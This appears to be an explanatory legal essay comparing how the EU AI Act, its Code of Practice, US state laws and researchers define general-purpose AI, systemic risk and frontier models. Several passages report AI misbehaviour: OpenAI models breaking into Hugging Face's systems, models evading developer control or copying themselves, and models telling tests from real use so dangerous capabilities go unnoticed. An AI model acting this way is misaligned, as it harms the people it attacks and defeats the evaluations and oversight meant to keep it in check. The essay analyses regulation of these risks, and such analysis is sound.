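"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides this ability into levels and rates systems separately for generality and performance. At the time, it placed ChatGPT and Llama 2 at the lowest general level, "emerging", which is roughly equal to an unskilled person. The next level, "competent", requires the performance of at least a median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. If "competently"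 had that meaning in the Act, its rules would have covered no model on sale when legislators were negotiating them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a percentage score based on tests of ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. A regulator would learn more from either scale than from a yes or no, but someone would still have to choose the score at which duties begin.

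The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "general AI" for systems that address a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance. It lists AGI as a synonym but notes that people often use AGI for something stronger. A company could truthfully call its chatbot AGI in ISO's sense, but most readers would badly misunderstand the claim.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. This is close to the Act's test but wider, since it includes AlphaFold 3, which fails the Commission's criterion because it produces neither language nor images. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, gives AlphaFold as an example of a model that is not general-purpose.

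| Term | What it mainly measures | 7-billion-parameter language model | Transcription model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model (AI Act) | Ability | Probably | No |
| Commission's indicative criterion | Amount of training, type of output | Not met | Met, but an exception applies |
| Foundation model (Bommasani and colleagues) | Training method and adaptability | Yes | Doubtful |
| General-purpose AI system (Gutierrez and colleagues) | Ability beyond the intended training | Yes, as part of a system | No |
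| General-purpose AI system (member states' 2022 draft) | Use intended by the provider | Yes, as part of a system | Yes, as part of a system |
| General AI (ISO) | Ability | Depends on "satisfactory" | No |
| General-purpose AI (Safety Report) | Ability or adaptability | Yes | No |
| AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Ability compared with people | Lowest general level at best | Narrow, at any level |

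### Models that stay inside a company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses this incident to ask whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses but never releases. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

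A provider's duties begin when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. For AI systems, duties can also begin when a company "puts into service" a system by supplying it for its own use. The Act doesn't extend this rule to models, so at first sight a provider that uses a model only internally has no duties for it.

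Recital 97 complicates this, because a model built into its provider's own system counts as placed on the market even if the provider only puts that system into service. But the model duties should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission infers from this exemption, in its guidelines, that internal use counts as placing on the market if the process is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

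Suppose a developer gives a new language model only to its own staff in Europe:

- If they use it to summarise the minutes of meetings, the duties probably don't apply.
- If they use it to rank job applicants, they do, because it affects people's rights.
- If they use it to handle requests that a paid service depends on, they do, because it is essential to the service.
- If they use it to write code for the company's next model, the answer is open.

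One of Pistillo's two main arguments for covering internal models is that "placing on the market" can be read broadly enough to include supply to the provider's own business. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the natural meaning and would remove most of the difference between the two triggers. Pistillo also cites the Commission's example of internal processes but omits its two conditions, so the example doesn't fully support the argument.

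The other argument is better. A model can do little useful work inside a company until someone gives it an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. Once the company puts that system into service, recital 97 treats the model as being on the market. This would cover almost all serious internal use, but the recital's exemption for internal processes applies "in any case", so even a model treated as being on the market can be exempt. Whether it is exempt depends on whether the internal process counts as "essential".

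Pistillo's example of AlphaEvolve shows how hard the word "essential" is to apply. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models, and Google has used it to make its data centres, chips and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models. Google could presumably have trained those models without it, at greater cost, which suggests that it was helpful but not essential. A company that could no longer build its next product without its internal model would find it hard to argue that the model was not essential.

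Pistillo also warns that an exemption would distort enforcement, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on narrow models but miss the most capable ones. According to figures from the evaluator METR that Pistillo cites, companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The distortion is smaller than it sounds, since few duties apply to an internal system unless it is high-risk. But Pistillo is right that keeping a model in-house does not make it harmless, as the Hugging Face incident showed. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

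Geography also limits the rules for models. If a company uses a model only in the United States, it is hard to say that it has supplied the model on the EU market. The rules for systems, however, can apply to a system abroad if someone uses its output in the EU.

### What the research exceptions leave out

The exception in Article 3(63) lets a company train a model, test it and discard it without documenting it for the AI Office. Recital 97 limits the exception to models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If a company's lawyers and recruiters start using a model during such a period, research is no longer its only purpose.

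The wording leaves a large gap because it doesn't specify which model's development the exception covers. Read literally, it could exempt a model used for a year to design its successor, since that is also research and development. Limiting the exception to work on the model itself would fit its purpose better, but the text doesn't require that.

Article 2(6) contains a stronger exemption, which removes models and systems from the Act altogether if their developers built them and put them into service solely for scientific research and development. Few general-purpose models will qualify, because developers usually plan to sell them as well. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research and exempts the latter only until the model or system goes on the market or into service.

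The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research is small in scale and done under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research aims to develop or improve a product. On this view, the exemption would cover a model that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that a company trains to speed up work on its next release. The comparison is useful, but REACH has a limit of one tonne a year, and no comparable limit exists for models. EU data protection law, by contrast, interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

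University researchers may lose the AI Act's research exemption when they publish a model. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the exemption in Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and that uploading it to a site such as Hugging Face may count as the latter, even if the download is free. Researchers could argue that they aren't engaged in a commercial activity, but under EU guidance on product rules, this is decided case by case, and non-profit bodies can be commercial too. Recital 109 excludes people who develop or use models for scientific research from the general-purpose duties, but recitals are not binding, and this one doesn't mention publication.

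Wernick and Meding wrote a month before the guidelines came out, and the risk now looks smaller than they feared. The Commission's footnote shows that it had little interest in non-commercial research models, and most university models use far less than 10²³ FLOP. Some research models do use more than that. BLOOM, published in 2022 by an international research collaboration, is a language model with 176 billion parameters, trained on about 366 billion tokens using roughly 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

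To reduce the risk, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models without the surrounding system and to restrict them to research use. They accept that this works poorly for general-purpose models, because the duties attach to the model itself. A university that followed the advice and still counted as a provider could also lose an exemption. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from most of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk, but under the guidelines a licence that permits only research use is not free and open-source.

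## Deciding whether a risk is systemic

The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, so it has to know which harms to look for. Different people use "systemic risk" to describe mass layoffs caused by AI, a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, and banks that fail one after another. Of these three, only the pathogen example is on the list of risks that the EU's Code of Practice gives to every signatory.

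### The three conditions in Article 3(65)

The definition, which the Commission reprints online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, contains three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. This can be due to the models' reach, or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
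- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build on it, to the people who use their products.

The word "specific" narrows the definition most. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) consider three readings of it in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The first requires the whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The second requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. The third requires only that the risk come from something the most advanced models can do, even if lesser models can do it too. The ability to write fluent text would be enough, so large-scale discrimination and false answers could count.

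They would prefer a broader definition but conclude that the second reading is legally correct. Their conclusion seems right. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is a matter of degree, and under recital 110, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as more than the ordinary ability to generate text or images.

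Suppose an older model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a new model adds 1 in 500. Expected deaths rise from 1 a year to 20, so this risk is specific to the new model's capabilities. Now suppose employers use one of these models to screen job applicants, and either model would wrongly reject 30,000 qualified people from a minority each year. That harm is large and nearly certain, but the new model makes it no worse, so the risk isn't specific to the new model's capabilities.

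Hacker and colleagues object that this allows an older model to lose its legal classification as a systemic risk when better models appear, even though neither the model nor its use has changed.

The market condition is strange in a definition that also covers health and fundamental rights. It may be there because the EU passed the Act under its power to harmonise the internal market. If "market" meant only commerce, a campaign that corrupted an election might not qualify, because it might hardly affect trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the EU market. The definition lists harm to fundamental rights among the causes of market impact, which gives them some support, but they concede that someone would still have to show the impact. The legal basis didn't force legislators to add this condition, since the Digital Services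 Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same basis and no such limit.

The third condition fits a flaw in one model that hundreds of products inherit. It fits less well when one person uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent, because that harm doesn't spread through a supply chain. Presumably the dangerous capability spreads instead, since it could be present in every product built on the model.

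The examples in Recital 110, reprinted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), are broader than the second reading of "specific" suggests. Besides weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, they include major accidents, harmful bias, disinformation, loss of privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city.

### The Code of Practice's procedure

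The Code's safety chapter, reproduced online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for people who want such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
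- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, in three steps:

1. It lists risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic, starting from the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65). It takes into account research, past incidents, monitoring of released models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel has told it.
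2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The three conditions of Article 3(65) are essential. Six other characteristics contribute: the risk grows with capability, grows with reach, materialises quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or lets a few actors do disproportionate damage. Possible sources include the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias) and its circumstances (such as the number of users).
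3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

Signatories must draw on the Code's examples in the first step. These include risks to privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security and non-human welfare, as well as concentration of power. The assessment can therefore cover slow and diffuse harms.

A provider applying these steps to job losses would place them under economic security. Job losses easily meet the market condition because they affect the labour market, and the effect would spread through the products that employers buy. It is less clear whether they meet the specificity condition. The provider would have to judge whether its new model displaces significantly more workers than the models employers already use, and it could honestly answer either way.

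Such discretion worries Carey (2025), whose *Regulating Uncertainty* argues that the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what "systemic risk" covers and uses the term as a proxy for not knowing what these models will do. The four compulsory risks reduce that discretion for companies that sign the Code, but those companies still have it over other risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will pay much attention to discrimination or false answers, because neither is one of the four.

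The Code also treats the two groups differently at the next stage, when a signatory decides whether each risk is acceptable. To decide, the signatory sets measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, but only for a risk it added itself.

### Banks that fail in sequence

In finance, "systemic risk" mainly refers to the way failure spreads from one institution to others. Suppose three banks each have €5 billion of capital to absorb losses. Bank A fails and repays none of the €8 billion it owes bank B. The loss wipes out B's capital, so B fails and repays none of the €7 billion it owes bank C. C then fails too, even if all its other loans are sound.

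EU financial law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market. It also states that every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. The AI Act is much more selective, attributing systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues think this contradicts decades of research on systemic risk, which focuses on how components interact rather than on the properties of any single component.

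Carey describes financial risk as internal and AI risk as external. Financial crises arise from connections within the financial system, while many AI risks arise from how a model interacts with society. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because a shock from outside the financial system can also start a crisis, which then spreads within it.

AI could cause a systemic failure in the financial sense without any advanced model. If many lenders use the same credit-scoring software, one error in it affects all of them at once. If trading programs trained on similar data all sell together, each sale pushes prices down for the others. Under the Code, such a chain reaction is only a contributing characteristic, so a risk can be systemic without one.

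### The Safety Report's two editions

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic category covers six areas: labour markets, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The report places cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks and the manipulation of public opinion under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

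In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the three headings but cut the systemic category to two topics, labour markets and human autonomy. They had narrowed the survey to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they mention bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the issues that only the earlier edition covered. The fact that a risk was dropped from the category therefore isn't evidence that it has become smaller or less systemic.

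The newer heading, human autonomy, covers weakening skills, excessive trust in automated advice and emotional dependence on chatbots. Weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control remain under other headings, although Bengio and colleagues say their categories can overlap, and unintended manipulation is close to the risks under human autonomy.

Their glossary nearly reverses the EU AI Act's first condition, that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities. It defines systemic risks as arising from changes that AI brings to behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". A risk could meet both definitions only if advanced capabilities caused it through a social change, as they might with job losses.

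### Research on slow and cumulative harm

Researchers often use "systemic" for harm that builds up across a society. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 documents, chosen from 1,781, and identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include the economy, democracy, discrimination, the environment, power and irreversible social change, but also control, security and warfare. They describe systemic risks as tending to be "cumulative rather than sudden events".

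The taxonomy's 13 categories are a good overview of the large-scale harms that academics discuss, but they are weak evidence of what academics mean by "systemic". The search also looked for phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "existential harm" and "societal impact", so the review could include documents that never use "systemic risk". Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition word for word but take it to mean large-scale societal risks in general, which leaves out the condition about high-impact capabilities. They don't judge how plausible any of the harms is.

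*Expert Assessment* (2025) proposes a narrower definition of systemic environmental risks, covering harms that arise primarily from AI's integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure rather than from its direct use of resources. This definition would include a rise in emissions because AI had made oil cheaper to extract, but not a data centre's electricity consumption. Both would fit the environmental category in Uuk's taxonomy.

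*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies "systemic" to the existential risk that people will slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and other institutions as AI takes over their work there. This could happen without any single breakthrough or hostile machine. It differs from loss of control as the Code defines it, because people in general could lose influence even if every model still obeyed its operator and shut down on request.

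The argument is a forecast, and its strength depends on the mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that gradual accounts assume both that AI progress continues uninterrupted and that human influence declines. Uninterrupted progress looks like a safer assumption after the past year than it did when the scenarios appeared. But it doesn't establish that human influence will decline, since institutions could respond to more capable AI by keeping people in charge.

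### Eight risks under four usages

The table compares the Code's list with the other usages. The research column follows Uuk and colleagues, and the Safety Report column covers only the category the report calls systemic.

| Risk | Code of Practice | Finance | Safety Report | Research taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Not in itself | No | Yes |
| Loss of control over a model | Yes | Not in itself | No | Yes |
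| Large-scale cyberattacks | Yes | If failure spreads between banks | No | Yes |
| Manipulation of large populations | Yes | Not in itself | No | Yes |
| Job losses | Only if the provider adds it | Not in itself | Yes, both editions | Yes |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Only if the provider adds it | If many banks depend on one supplier | 2025 only | Yes |
| Loss of privacy | Only if the provider adds it | Not in itself | 2025 only | Yes, on a large scale |
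| Loss of human skills and independent judgement | Only if the provider adds it | Not in itself | 2026 only | Probably |

The Code names the first four of these eight risks and the Safety Report's category contains the last four, so the two don't overlap here. They could overlap in practice if a provider decided that job losses, for example, met the conditions of Article 3(65).

"Not in itself" appears often in the finance column because the financial definition depends on a risk's effect on the financial system, whatever the cause. For example, a pandemic started with an AI-designed virus could well bring down banks, and the bank failures would then make it a systemic event in finance.

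The research column includes nearly everything, so the fact that researchers regard a harm as a systemic risk of AI is weak evidence that a provider has to assess it.

### California's "catastrophic risk"

California's SB 53, as reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" and does not use the word "systemic". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of several listed things. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, these include helping to create or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,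 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible.

As an example of sudden harm, suppose an agent built on a frontier model breaks into a chemical plant's control system without meaningful human oversight and releases gas that kills 12 people and seriously injures 48. This single incident has 60 victims and results from conduct on the list, so a foreseeable and material risk of it is a catastrophic risk. With 38 injured instead of 48, the total would be exactly 50, which isn't "more than 50", so the event would count only if the property damage exceeded $1 billion. The EU's category of cyber offence has no such thresholds. A provider there has to consider whether its model enables large-scale attacks, regardless of how many people a particular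 attack would hurt.

A slow harm can be much larger and still not count. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Suppose a similar decline spread through a health service. Over ten years, when the software was unavailable, doctors missed 600 tumours they would once have found, and 200 patients died as a result. That is four times the number of deaths in the statute, but there was no single incident and the software did nothing on the list.

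The same two conditions exclude job losses, whatever their cost, and lost wages are not clearly damage to property. Three of the EU's four named risks have a counterpart in the Californian list, but manipulation does not. A campaign that changed an election result without killing anyone would therefore fall under the EU's rules but outside the Californian definition.

### When a study's "systemic risk" is a different one

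Research that starts from the Act's definition may still classify systemic risks differently from the Code. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave participants the text of Article 3(65) and four categories of systemic risk: disruption of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks; harm to democratic processes; CBRN and other serious risks to public health and safety; and harmful bias and discrimination.

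The Code, published some seven months later, also has four categories, but they differ from the study's. CBRN risks appear in both lists, and the study's categories of cyberattacks and threats to democracy partly match two of the Code's. The remaining category is bias in the study and loss of control in the Code. A provider that cited the study to show that experts considered a safeguard effective against "systemic risk" might have evidence about bias, but it would have none about loss of control, which the Code obliges it to assess. The provider would need the results for each category separately.

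Uuk's paper records that academics discuss AI's effect on inequality, but it doesn't test whether this harm is specific to the most advanced models. So although the paper uses the Act's definition, it would be a mistake to cite its 13 categories to argue that providers must already assess this harm.

### The case for the narrower sense

The best argument for the EU's narrower sense is that it ties duties to risks that a model provider can test for. Before releasing a model, a provider can test whether it finds software vulnerabilities or helps a novice make a pathogen. If the results are bad, the provider can add safeguards or withhold the model. It can't run a comparable test for effects on the labour market. Bengio and colleagues warn that even tests based on real work tasks may not reliably predict effects on jobs and wages, because these also depend on how quickly employers adopt AI and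 whether they use it to replace staff or to help them.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter also wanted a narrow scope. In their statement on the final text, they say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they ask the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A short list of risks also makes it harder for a company to fill its report with easy topics and neglect the worst risks.

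Testability doesn't fully explain the list. A provider can easily test for discrimination by submitting the same job application under different names and comparing the results, but discrimination isn't one of the four. Manipulation is on the list even though it is harder to test. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and by 9 after they talked to another person, but evidence from outside the laboratory remains limited. Specificity explains the list better, because persuasiveness increases with a model's scale, whereas older models discriminate too.

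The narrow sense of systemic risk gives providers a more manageable job, but they cannot yet do it reliably because tests for the named risks are also imperfect. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says safety benchmarks for systemic risks are still in development and proposes using them alongside measures of capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed.

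Hacker and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to put these duties on only some models, such as sparing small firms and concentrating enforcement. They object to building that choice into the meaning of "systemic risk", because it implies that lesser models can't cause systemic harm. Their counterexample is software that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, which doesn't require a frontier model. They would define the risk broadly and list separately which models have duties, which would be clearer and would let legislators keep the present burden on providers.

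It wouldn't by itself give anyone a duty to assess the diffuse harms, though other rules cover some of them. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects, including those on fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. When one of these services contains a general-purpose model, recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the Act's corresponding duties for the model are met, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to particular uses, such as credit scoring.

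Carey identifies a gap between these regimes, where a system can cause systemic harm but avoid close oversight because its use isn't on the high-risk list. Job losses across an economy and the slow decline of professional skills are likely to fall into this gap, because they come from many ordinary products and no single provider can see the total. Governments are better placed to monitor these harms. Bengio and colleagues suggest that policymakers track AI adoption, employment and wages by occupation, but note that adoption data by occupation remains scarce, particularly outside the United States.

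## Deciding whether a model counts as frontier

Duties to assess systemic or catastrophic risk apply only to the developers of certain advanced models. California, New York and Illinois call these "frontier models" and identify them by training compute. The EU's AI Act does not use the word "frontier" but targets much the same group. Researchers usually use it to mean a model close to the best available, so they sometimes classify models differently than these laws do.

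### Where the term came from

The word "frontier" became common in AI policy in 2023. In July of that year, Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments regulate "frontier AI", meaning highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would take effect too late.

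They left out models deliberately built to be dangerous in one narrow field, because they thought other laws should already cover those. A general model that could be fine-tuned for the same purpose would still count.

Regulators would find it hard to determine which models "could" have dangerous capabilities, so "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests focusing on foundation models that advance the state of the art. Nobody could reliably predict which next-generation models would be dangerous, so the paper recommends assuming that any of them might be. According to the paper, the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such capabilities. That judgement is harder to defend for today's models, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

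Later in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The definition did not mention danger. Under a strict reading, no model stays frontier for long, because it becomes one of the existing models on release. The UK government avoided this problem when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, by defining frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

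### Danger, comparison and compute

A definition can identify frontier models by the harm they could do, by how they compare with the best models, or by a fixed amount of training compute. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is the best model available and can help a novice make a pathogen. By 2028, a dozen better models exist.

- **Comparison with the best:** the model was frontier in 2026 and no longer is in 2028.
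- **Dangerous capability:** it is still frontier, because it can still help someone make a pathogen.
- **A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP:** it is still frontier, but so is a harmless model of the same size. An equally dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not.

A test of dangerous capability comes closest to what governments worry about, but it depends on safety evaluations that are still unreliable and that give results only after most of the money has been spent.

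Comparing models is easier, since researchers can use published benchmark scores. But they have no agreed rule for how close to the best a model must be to count as frontier, or for how to classify a model that leads in mathematics but lags in programming. A comparative test would always cover at least one model, even if every model on the market were harmless.

One advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. It is harder for outsiders to check because many developers do not publish the figure.

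The choice of test mattered less in 2023 than it does now, because the models that advanced the state of the art were mostly the largest ones and the most likely to develop dangerous capabilities first. A model's rank was therefore a reasonable stand-in for danger, and compute was a reasonable stand-in for rank. The three tests give different results as models age, because a model that falls behind its rivals keeps whatever dangerous capabilities it had.

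### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A chess program doesn't qualify, however large, because it isn't a foundation model. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

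The threshold in the state laws matches the one in the earlier Executive Order 14110, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. President Biden issued that order in October 2023 to make developers of models above the threshold report to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California did not adopt the order's much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

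A company's duties depend on two further definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Intended compute counts, so a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run it expects to exceed the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

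Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the law's fines apply only to them. For example, a start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP must publish the transparency report, but California can't fine it under this law for failing to. If a company with $10 billion in revenue controls the start-up, California can fine it, because the parent's revenue counts.

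The California law uses "frontier" in two senses. Its definitions set a numerical threshold, but its instructions for a yearly review use the word in the ordinary comparative sense, requiring officials to consider whether the definition still covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Legislators knew the threshold was only an approximation, and they also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

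Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier model" almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

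The remaining differences are mostly at the edges:

- **Territory.** New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. This excludes few companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's advice, argues that the laws of all three states reach any developer whose models people there can use.
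- **Universities.** New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. California has no such exemption, and neither did the version of the Illinois bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage.
- **Start of coverage.** Illinois refers to a person who "initiates the training" of a frontier model but omits California's words about intended compute. The result is probably the same, but a company halfway through a large run would have more room to argue that it isn't a frontier developer yet.
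- **Access for researchers.** Under all three laws, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Illinois adds research to that list.
- **Meaning of "AI model".** California and New York define it in words close to the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. Illinois does not define it separately. This hardly affects the compute test, since the operations that count are those used in training.
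- **Timing.** Illinois requires large developers to register from January 2027, but it delays the duty to publish a risk framework until 2028.

South Korea also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A decree under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines this threshold with other criteria. The resulting safety duties apply to AI systems rather than models.

### The EU's counterpart

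Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, defines these as capabilities that equal or surpass those of the leading general-purpose models. This is very close to the definition of "frontier" that the UK used at Bletchley, although the Act doesn't use the word. The standard is relative to other models, and the European Commission confirms in its 2025 guidelines that it isn't a fixed level of capability.

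The EU also uses a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reprints the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows that the Act still presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can contest this. In the three US states, by contrast, a foundation model above the threshold is a frontier model regardless of evidence about its abilities.

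#### Contesting the presumption

The provider has to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be long before the model exists. In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure.

When notifying the European Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It also strongly advises providers to submit details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and expected use of tools. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds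 the threshold, so the argument is easier to make at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than at 9 × 10²⁵.

A provider can't avoid the classification by promising safeguards, such as a filter for dangerous answers, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk those safeguards are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments against classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

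The European Commission's *Article 52* works better for a model that never reached the frontier than for one that has fallen behind it. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model as having systemic risk, but the article has no similar procedure for models classified through the compute presumption. If such a model was among the best when its provider notified the Commission and is mediocre three years later, it no longer meets the definition of high-impact capabilities, but the provider has no explicit way to get that confirmed.

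#### Models below 10²⁵ FLOP

A model below the compute threshold can still have systemic risk. It meets the definition if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission considers that the provider's duties begin at that moment. The provider might not realise this, because under the guidelines only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify.

The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII (reprinted in Prighter's *Annex XIII*), which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered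 business users in the EU have access to it.

The Commission can designate a model for having "an impact equivalent" to that of high-impact capabilities, so it could designate a popular model that no researcher would call frontier. This seems unlikely to happen soon. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had given lower priority to rules on the designation criteria. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

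### What counts towards the total

A compute threshold also needs a rule for what to count. The European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The states name a few activities and do not address the rest.

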